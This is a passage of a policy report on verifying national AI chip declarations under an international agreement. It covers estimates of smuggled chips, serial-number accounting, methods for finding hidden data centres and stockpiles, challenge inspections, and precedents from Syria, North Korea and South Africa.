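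The diversion model begins with public allegations from 2024 and 2025. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
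| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Three smaller cases | 466 | 147 |
| Total, as published | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the total. Both are uncertain, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also discounts the allegations for general inaccuracy, with a median of 80% accurate. In simplified form, the calculation is:

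smuggled chips = alleged chips × share accurate × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Taking three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the others gives about 190,000 H100e. Reducing that by a fifth for inaccuracy leaves about 150,000. The total then depends mostly on how much smuggling the authorities and journalists have detected:

| Share detected | Implied total, H100e |
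|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation, which draws random values for all of these inputs, gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The ends of that interval are close to what the simple calculation gives for detection rates of 80% and 10%. The accuracy assumption matters much less than the detection rate, because raising accuracy from 61% to 94%, the ends of its range, increases the total by only about half.

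No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 25% partly on the rates for tax evasion (also about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier deals. That is plausible, but a careful smuggler who makes one large delivery might leave nothing to connect it with later ones.

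The report is also inconsistent about the range of detection rates. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference hardly affects the median, but it changes the low end of the smuggling estimate. In the simple calculation, a detection rate of 60% implies about 60,000 more smuggled H100e than a rate of 80%. A state defending a low declaration would therefore prefer the wider range.

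### Estimating sales inside China

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers by what each sells. Dealers are fairly easy to find because Chinese law does not ban the sale of these chips. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. One dealer told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

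Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers sold smuggled chips in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. The model allows for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, almost $400 million of it through one company.

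Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and increases its total accordingly. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model. The published estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes this interval narrower than either model's own. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were independent, but both models rely on press reports and include some of the same transactions. Negotiators should probably treat 290,000 as a less secure lower limit than it looks.

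### Other estimates

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in the previous year, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although sellers may have exaggerated and several may have advertised the same chips.

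*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025 to CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024. It treated all 140,000 as H100s, whereas Epoch AI assumes that some were weaker A100s and converts the total to 103,000 H100 equivalents.

| H100e, median | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI) | 159,000 |
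| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |
| 90% interval | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The intervals overlap almost completely, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from it. ChinaTalk's revision after the Supermicro case became public is a better indication of how uncertain the estimates are. That one indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

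New cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 2026 charges could mean that there was more smuggling than Epoch AI thought, which would raise the estimate. Or investigators may have found a larger share of the same total, which would narrow the range without changing the estimate.

ChinaTalk also estimated the total for all of China. It put legal imports at about 460,000 H100e, domestic production at 904,000 and smuggled chips at 452,000, or about 1.8 million inside the country. Chinese companies also had access to roughly 1 million H100e abroad, which other states would declare under a territorial rule. The count does not subtract chips that have burned out.

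### A worked balance

A hypothetical state has a recorded chip stock slightly smaller than China's and, for simplicity, smuggled imports on the scale that Epoch AI estimates for China.

| Line of the account | H100e |
|---|---|
| Domestic production | 600,000 |
| Legal imports | + 650,000 |
| Exports | − 20,000 |
| Certified scrap | − 30,000 |
| Stock on record | 1,200,000 |
| Declared stock | 1,500,000 |

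The state has declared 300,000 more chips than can be accounted for from the records, so it has admitted to holding chips that arrived illegally or without documents. The other parties want to know whether it has declared all such chips.

| Smuggled chips | Expected total | Missing from the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.49 million | None |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 360,000 |
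| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |

The declared 1.5 million H100e is 360,000 below the median estimate but just inside the interval. If the estimate is sound, there is a little more than a one-in-twenty chance that the state has declared everything. That justifies suspicion and more inspections, but the accounts cannot prove cheating. A state could also read the published estimate before declaring and choose a figure just above the low end of the interval.

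A gap of 360,000 H100e would matter a great deal if the chips existed. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, they could together perform 3.6 × 10²⁰. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 278,000 seconds, or 3.2 days

This assumes eight-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed, the run would take about eight days.

Both figures also assume that the state has gathered the chips into one well-connected cluster. Smuggled chips often arrive in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them. A batch of 2,000 H100s would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than six days to perform 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft.

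### Replacing estimates with serial numbers

The interval is so wide because outsiders have to guess how many chips left the recorded supply chain. Parties to an agreement could do better by comparing the serial numbers of all chips that designers and server makers have sold with those in all the states' registers. Any chip that was sold but that nobody has declared would go on a list of missing chips, along with its last known buyer.

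If the list contained 700,000 H100e, investigators would know roughly how much compute was missing worldwide without estimating a detection rate, but not which country it was in. Some of the chips would be scrap, some would belong to owners below the reporting threshold, and some would be in states outside the agreement.

Serial numbers could also help test one state's declaration. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. Here the marked fish would be smuggled chips that investigators had already traced to the state. If the state has declared 300,000 smuggled H100e and its register contains 45% of the traced chips, its true total is probably about:

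300,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 667,000

With 5,000 traced chips, random error would be only about 3% either way, but bias is a larger risk. A government that knew which chips investigators had traced could declare those and hide the rest, making its declaration look more complete than it was. The other parties should keep their list of traced chips secret until the state has submitted its declaration. They would also need evidence that the traced chips had reached that state and stayed there, which court cases often don't provide.

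### Amnesty for holders

A private owner who declares smuggled chips may be admitting an offence, or at least supplying evidence against the seller. The risk depends on where the owner is. US authorities say they have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Evertiq. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged buyers with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers. In China, dealing in the chips is legal, but an owner might still fear being blacklisted by the US or losing its supplier.

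An amnesty that protects owners from prosecution but takes their chips would probably fail. Suppose a company paid $120 million for 2,400 H100s, as one customer in China reportedly did, and thinks it has a 25% chance of discovery. If declaring the chips means losing them, it loses $120 million for certain. If it hides them, its expected loss is:

0.25 × ($120 million + fine)

Hiding the chips is cheaper for the company unless the fine exceeds $360 million. If the company can instead declare the chips and keep using them under inspection, even a modest fine makes declaring them the better choice.

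Any amnesty should be narrow. It could cover possession of chips sold before the cut-off date, for owners who declare them within a few months. Brokers and organisers would remain open to prosecution, so cases such as the one against Liaw could continue. Washington might still object to letting Chinese companies keep smuggled chips. Repeating the amnesty would be a mistake, because smugglers would then expect another.

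### Purchase and supervised storage

Buying the chips avoids rewarding the owner with continued use, but it costs more. The Supermicro servers were worth about $17,700 per H100e at the maker's price. At that rate, the missing 360,000 H100e in the example would cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI says that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, which would raise the cost to $9.6–12.8 billion. However, older chips should be cheaper by the time an agreement starts.

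A generous price could also attract new smuggling. To prevent this, the buyer could accept only chips whose serial numbers show a first sale before the cut-off date, and pay less than the market price for working chips. At that price, few owners would sell voluntarily unless the agreement also restricted how they could use the chips. Buying chips makes most sense for small lots, since visiting 20 scattered chips for years might cost inspectors more than buying them once.

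Supervised storage would suit chips whose ownership is in dispute. The system that Gigabyte traced to Malaysia held 72 Blackwell chips, and Chinese documents indicate that it was collateral for a loan of about $14 million, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). The holder, a lender and an earlier buyer might all claim such hardware. Inspectors could seal it in a warehouse and count it while a court decided who owned it.

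Stored chips are easy to inspect, but their owners earn nothing from them while they lose value. A monitored data centre is the better option for most working chips, because owners could keep renting them out and inspectors would know where they are.

### Chips in states outside the agreement

A state that has not joined the agreement has no duty to declare anything, but exporters in member states can still report what they shipped there. If those exporters have shipped 500,000 H100e to non-members, the world account should list these chips on a separate line, as last known to be outside the agreement. Treating them as accounted for would let a member state hide chips by buying them through a non-member.

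The parties have some influence over new shipments because their companies make the chips, and could limit supply to buyers that accept a register and inspections. The United States is already moving in this direction. In November 2026 it announced a licensing rule for advanced chips that covers data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

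Chips already in a non-member state are harder to reach, but their owners may still need foreign customers, repairs, loans or buildings. DayOne, which hopes to sell shares in the United States, told its lenders within days of the blacklisting that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix. Similar pressure could persuade other owners to accept inspections. It could also persuade them to sell their chips to a buyer who needs none of these things, so the parties should ask for serial numbers before they threaten to cut off an owner's access to them.

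## Searching for undeclared stockpiles and data centres

If the world's chip accounts fall short by several hundred thousand H100e, searchers know roughly how many chips are missing but not where they are. The chips could be running in a few large data centres, spread among many small owners or in storage. A large data centre draws power and gives off heat day and night, so satellites and electricity records may reveal it. A small cluster looks like any other business from outside, and stored chips draw no electricity and give off no heat. To find small clusters and stored chips, searchers need sales records and people who know where the chips are.

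### Power, heat and cooling

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw about 7 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network need power too, and Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 megawatts for a site with this many chips. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to what the computing equipment uses.

Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but typically needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

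In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the program, acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. If a program scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would also have 10,000 buildings to rule out.

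Infrared images may help find undeclared data centres, because a data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can show details as small as 3.5 metres, which is probably enough to see the heat from data halls, chillers and substations.

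Electricity records can also reveal a data centre's large, steady load, but many other customers have similar loads. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. It also has smelters, chip factories and paper mills. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. A cluster that draws less than about 100 kilowatts looks the same as millions of shops, offices and cold stores. Utilities' records cover only the power they supply, and foreign searchers would need the suspected state's cooperation to see them.

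Once searchers have found a suspicious electrical load, a power meter on site could help show what it is for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, pointed out in April that no published study had measured how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured this in October using simulated data. With at least two readings a second, their method detected 96% or more of the training runs at sites that claimed to be doing only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

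Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed, and in the worst case more than tripled it. Nobody has yet shown that the detection method works as well in a real building, and it needs a meter at a site that searchers already know about.

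### What open-source trackers have found

Researchers without access to secret intelligence have located a large share of the world's AI computing power. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with computing power equivalent to about 2.5 million H100 chips, or roughly 15% of the world total. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total.

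Most of these sites were never secret. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers find them through company announcements, news reports, databases, social media, satellite images and their own earlier work. They then use images and permits to estimate each site's capacity. The 44% is therefore a better measure of how openly companies build than of the chance of finding a hidden site.

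More chips can be traced to owners than to buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. They expect further work to explain most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, though a million chips would still be enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

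The study by the Federation of American Scientists shows that once a data centre's location is known, images can be used to check what companies report about it. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had applied to run 15.

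Estimates of capacity are less precise. Epoch AI's method, applied to the cooling equipment at Colossus, gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. That range is 300 megawatts wide, enough to power 300,000 H100e at a kilowatt per chip. Satellites could therefore confirm that a declared campus is very large, but inspectors would have to go inside to find an extra 10,000 chips.

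The federation's study concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, but better suited to following construction. If an informant names a building, analysts can also check archived images from the years when it was built. Images of the unfinished foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders planned.

### Finding small and scattered clusters

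Scher and colleagues rate eleven search methods by the size of cluster each can find. One table covers a government searching its own territory, and the other covers international verification. The ratings are their judgments rather than test results. The sizes below are in H100 equivalents (H100e). The draft's other two methods are compulsory reporting and payments to owners.

| Method | Search at home | International search |
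|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful down to 1,000; somewhat down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Inspections | Very useful down to 100; somewhat at 16 | The same |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful down to 10,000; somewhat at 1,000 | The same |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful down to 10,000 | Very useful down to 10,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Very useful down to 100; somewhat at 16 | Somewhat useful down to 16 |
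| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Black-market monitoring | Somewhat useful at 1,000; very useful at 100 and 16 | Very useful from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16 | Not useful |
| Tracking through chip firmware | Somewhat useful at 100 and 16 | The same |

The ratings for satellites and electricity don't go below 1,000 H100e. Below that size, the search depends on records and people. Supply-chain records are the obvious place to start. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors might only need to check samples of a company's sales records. Police can also pose as buyers or sellers of chips, though doing so in another country would violate its sovereignty.

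Interviews can reach people who never appear in sales records, such as the technicians who install cooling systems. Inspectors can question several people separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues warn that this works only if those hiding something cannot lie convincingly, and that better lie-detection technology could be abused.

Whistleblowers come forward on their own, so searchers do not have to know whom to ask. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple enough to start soon, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is:

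1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows about a site has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% for a data centre known to 200 people and 5% for a cluster run by five. If the state picks its staff so carefully that each has a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance for the data centre drops to 18%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would involve many people, but that cannot justify their "very useful" rating for a cluster of 16 chips, which one or two technicians could look after.

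A whistleblower programme also has to protect people from their own governments. At a minimum, informants would need a safe way to contact foreign inspectors, and probably a country that would accept them and their families. Scher and colleagues add that national leaders could present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty; but a government that is hiding the chips is unlikely to do so.

An organisation could split a forbidden training run across many clusters, each below the reporting limits. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting them. Each site might escape notice, but the organisation would have to move a great deal of money and trust many people, so investigators would do better to look for the organisation than to search buildings one at a time.

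Intelligence agencies can combine informants, intercepted messages and hacked records without the permission of the country they are investigating. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power. They may learn little from network traffic, however, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Evidence from spies is also hard for other countries to check, and an agency may refuse to show it for fear of exposing its source.

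### Chips in storage

A stockpile of 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would be 1,250 servers and take up part of an ordinary warehouse. Satellites can photograph the warehouse but not its contents, and neither thermal images nor electricity records help. Few people need to know about the stockpile, so a whistleblower is less likely than at a working data centre.

The best evidence usually dates from before the chips went into storage. If the parties have matched sellers' serial numbers against the registers, they know each missing chip's last recorded buyer and can ask to see the hardware. Without serial numbers, searchers would have to choose among thousands of warehouses with little to guide them.

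Stored chips cannot train a model until someone installs them in a building with enough power and cooling. This gives the other parties a second chance to detect them, particularly if they watch for new substations and for data centres with far more power than their declared chips need. But the warning could be short if the building already exists. Once running, 10,000 H100s would reach the training limit in the MIRI draft in 28 hours.

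Stored chips also lose value as newer chips reach the market, so keeping a stockpile for long is unattractive today. An agreement that stopped production would remove much of this disadvantage. The parties therefore have good reason to look for stockpiles before it takes effect, while sellers still have their records.

### Challenge inspections

A visit can usually prove that a suspicious building contains AI chips, which none of these methods can do. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data centre can immediately see what it is. Challenge inspections give one party the right to demand such a visit to a site that another party has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and six of them include challenge inspections, including the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

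The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules. Any party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control, but must explain why it suspects a violation. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so a suspected state and a few allies cannot block the inspection.

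The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can negotiate over the boundary of the area to be searched, but must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must also start recording all vehicles that leave the site, to discourage anyone from removing evidence in the meantime.

The state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or have inspectors enter only a random sample of rooms, which they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

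START I's suspect-site inspections were much narrower, covering only factories on an agreed list, but the inspecting side did not have to present evidence. START inspectors regularly used their quota of routine visits. By contrast, no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, even over Syria's undeclared sites.

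The lack of requests more likely reflects the risks of making a formal challenge than successful deterrence, since accusations of violations have been common. A government that makes a challenge may expose an intelligence source and invite a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the result embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this by combining the two models. Each party could have a fixed number of visits a year to any location, without giving reasons. If parties used most of their visits even when they had no particular suspicion, a visit would not be an accusation. The number would have to be small enough that nobody could use the visits to harass companies or explore military bases.

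The notice period should depend on what inspectors are looking for. Five days might be acceptable for a large data centre, since satellite images could show lorries removing the servers, and an empty hall with a 10-megawatt connection would need an explanation. An emptied warehouse would look normal, so the 24 hours' notice that the IAEA's Additional Protocol allows for many visits would be more appropriate for suspected stockpiles.

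Managed access should be easier in a data centre than in a weapons laboratory, because inspectors can count racks and identify chips without seeing any data, though at a military site even the layout may be secret. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that every measure that provides more assurance may also reveal something strategically valuable, while limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts. Domestic opponents of an agreement can use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

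A government can also refuse access that it has promised to give. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and announced the following month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation of the procedure, and possibly as a sign of a more serious violation. The other parties would then have grounds to act without proving what was at the site.

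### The chance of finding a hidden site

Several weak methods can be strong in combination. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds a site is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that one method succeeds. The probabilities below are invented, and cover a search lasting several years:

| Method | Running site, 10,000 H100e | Running site, 100 H100e | 10,000 H100e in storage |
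|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Electricity records | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales records | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Interviews | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Whistleblowers | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| State intelligence | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| At least one method | 90% | 35% | 63% |

For the large running site, the probability that all six methods fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.7, or about 10%. Together, the methods therefore have about a 90% chance of finding the site, although none has more than a 50% chance on its own.

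This is too optimistic if the methods can fail for the same reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellites and electricity records as independent, but both depend on the site using a lot of power. Interviews, whistleblowers and much of state intelligence all depend on somebody talking. A state that takes secrecy seriously will probably weaken several methods at once.

Suppose half of all hidden sites are well protected, so that each method is only a fifth as likely to find them as in the table, and 1.8 times as likely to find the others, which keeps each method's average the same. The combined chance of finding a site is then 32% for the well-protected sites and almost 100% for the rest, or 66% overall. The share of sites that escape rises from a tenth to a third. These sites would also tend to belong to the states that planned most carefully.

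More methods also produce more false alarms. If searchers screen 100,000 buildings and each of the six methods wrongly flags one building in a thousand, they will have to investigate about 600 innocent buildings. Requiring two methods to agree would cut that to one or two, if the errors are independent, but it would also reduce the chance of finding the large site from 90% to 61%. Searchers could respond to a flag from one method by taking more satellite images or asking questions, and keep challenge inspections for buildings that two or more methods flag.

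### Where a state would choose to hide chips

A state that wants to hide chips can study the search and look for its weakest point. In 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, published an analysis of such detection gaps using game theory, the study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

Ansari reports several of the RAND analysis's findings about possible signals. One signal is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-and-add steps, which is distinctive in AI work. Another is power use, but training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is too little to stand out among ordinary commercial customers. The RAND analysis also found that identity checks on cloud customers do not depend on a computing threshold, because they concern who the customer is and what it intends. These checks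 could therefore reveal a small project that power monitoring would miss, but only if the project rents its chips from a company that cooperates.

A simple game, again with invented numbers, shows how a gap affects both sides. The searchers have a fixed budget, and the hiding state knows how they will divide it. The state can either run its chips or store them.

| How searchers spend their budget | Chance of finding running chips | Chance of finding stored chips |
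|---|---|---|
| All on satellites and electricity data | 60% | 0% |
| All on records and informants | 30% | 40% |
| One-seventh on the former, six-sevenths on the latter | 34% | 34% |

If the searchers spend their whole budget on satellites and electricity data, the state stores its chips unused and escapes detection. If they spend it all on records and informants, the state runs the chips and has a 30% chance of being caught. The best split makes storing the chips and running them equally risky. Satellites and electricity data have the highest success rate in the table but get only a seventh of the budget, because the state can avoid them entirely by leaving the chips switched off.

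Whether a 34% chance of discovery is enough to deter the state depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Hiding the chips does not pay if:

chance of discovery × loss if caught > chance of escape × gain from hiding

If the other parties have a 34% chance of finding hidden chips, deterring a state from hiding them requires the loss from being caught to be almost twice the gain from going undetected. If the chance is 90%, a loss of one-ninth of the gain would be enough. For a state that expected secret AI development to give it a decisive military advantage, even severe sanctions might be too small a loss at 34%, and the other parties would need a much better chance of finding the chips.

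## Correcting an incomplete declaration and judging whether it is a breach

Once a search finds chips that a state did not declare, the other parties have to decide whether the state made a mistake or cheated, and what it must do next. Inspectors had doubts about the first declarations of Syria, North Korea, South Africa and Iraq, and the four cases ended very differently.

### Syria's chemical weapons

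Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a month after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, that nearly led to American air strikes on the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships took abroad in 2014 for destruction. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared.

Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. At a military research site where Syria had declared no chemical weapons work, their samples contained traces of chemicals linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX. By September 2021, Syria had amended its declaration 17 times as a result of investigators' discoveries, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 20 amendments by October 2024. If the omissions had been honest mistakes, Syria would probably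 have corrected some of them before inspectors found them.

The OPCW kept a list of unresolved issues with Syria's declaration. By May 2026 it had reported 26 and settled only 7, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

The OPCW penalized Syria late and to little effect. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve the problems with its declaration, declare any remaining weapons and identify the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote. This was seven and a half years after Syria's first declaration, and Syria had used chemical weapons while its inventory was still in dispute.

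The deadlock ended only when President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 sites. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

In June the new government corrected the declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the correction added a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and some empty munitions (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. In early November, a team identified more suspected equipment (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation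 in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). On 23 November, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical rocket (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

Even a cooperative government may be unable to complete its declaration. Syria's foreign minister said in October that his country had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, but that the old regime had hidden or destroyed other records (Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026)). The army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

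The OPCW's members relaxed their standard accordingly. In 2021 they had said that Syria would regain its rights once it completed every step demanded of it. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council take partial progress into account, and the Council restored the rights in July 2026. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for a new government that is willing to help but has inherited a false register and few records.

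### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's initial report to the IAEA, in May 1992, listed about 90 grams of separated plutonium. The government said its scientists had extracted it from damaged reactor fuel in a single test in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant and worked out the plutonium's age. One form of it, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with a half-life of 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium that has built up, so the amount present later depends on the number of years, t, since the extraction:

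americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year and 16% after three. Plutonium extracted in a single test should all be the same age, but the samples indicated at least three extractions between 1989 and 1991.

The inspectors now knew that the report was false, but not whether North Korea had a few more grams of plutonium or several kilograms. They hoped to find out from the two suspected waste sites. When North Korea refused them access, the IAEA's board ruled on 1 April 1993 that the country was in breach, less than eleven months after the initial report. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which merely called on North Korea to comply.

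In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record which rod came from which position. That destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. A deal with the United States later that year froze the plants but postponed the check of North Korea's initial report from 1992. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody outside the country has ever established what the initial report should have contained.

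### South Africa's production records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report that October. The report covered the country's highly enriched uranium but did not mention that much of it had come from six nuclear bombs, which the government had secretly built and then dismantled. Safeguards required the government to list its nuclear material but not to disclose how it had used that material.

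The agency's member states had asked it to check that the list was complete. Inspectors therefore went through the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium, and calculated how much it could have made. For any enrichment plant:

product = feed × (feed share − waste share) ÷ (product share − waste share)

Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) into a product containing 90% uranium-235. It made 347 kilograms of product if its waste contained 0.40% uranium-235, but 403 kilograms if the waste contained 0.35%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the waste figure could therefore hide 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

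The inspectors' first calculations for the South African plant did not match the declared stock. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme and invited the agency to examine it. Staff had destroyed many weapons documents, but inspectors could still use the production records, question people who had worked on the bombs, and visit the buildings and test shafts. In September 1993 the agency reported that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Reaching that conclusion had taken almost two years, even though the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

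### Iraq's changing declarations

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and any material usable in nuclear weapons. In April 1991 Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles, and denied having biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme.

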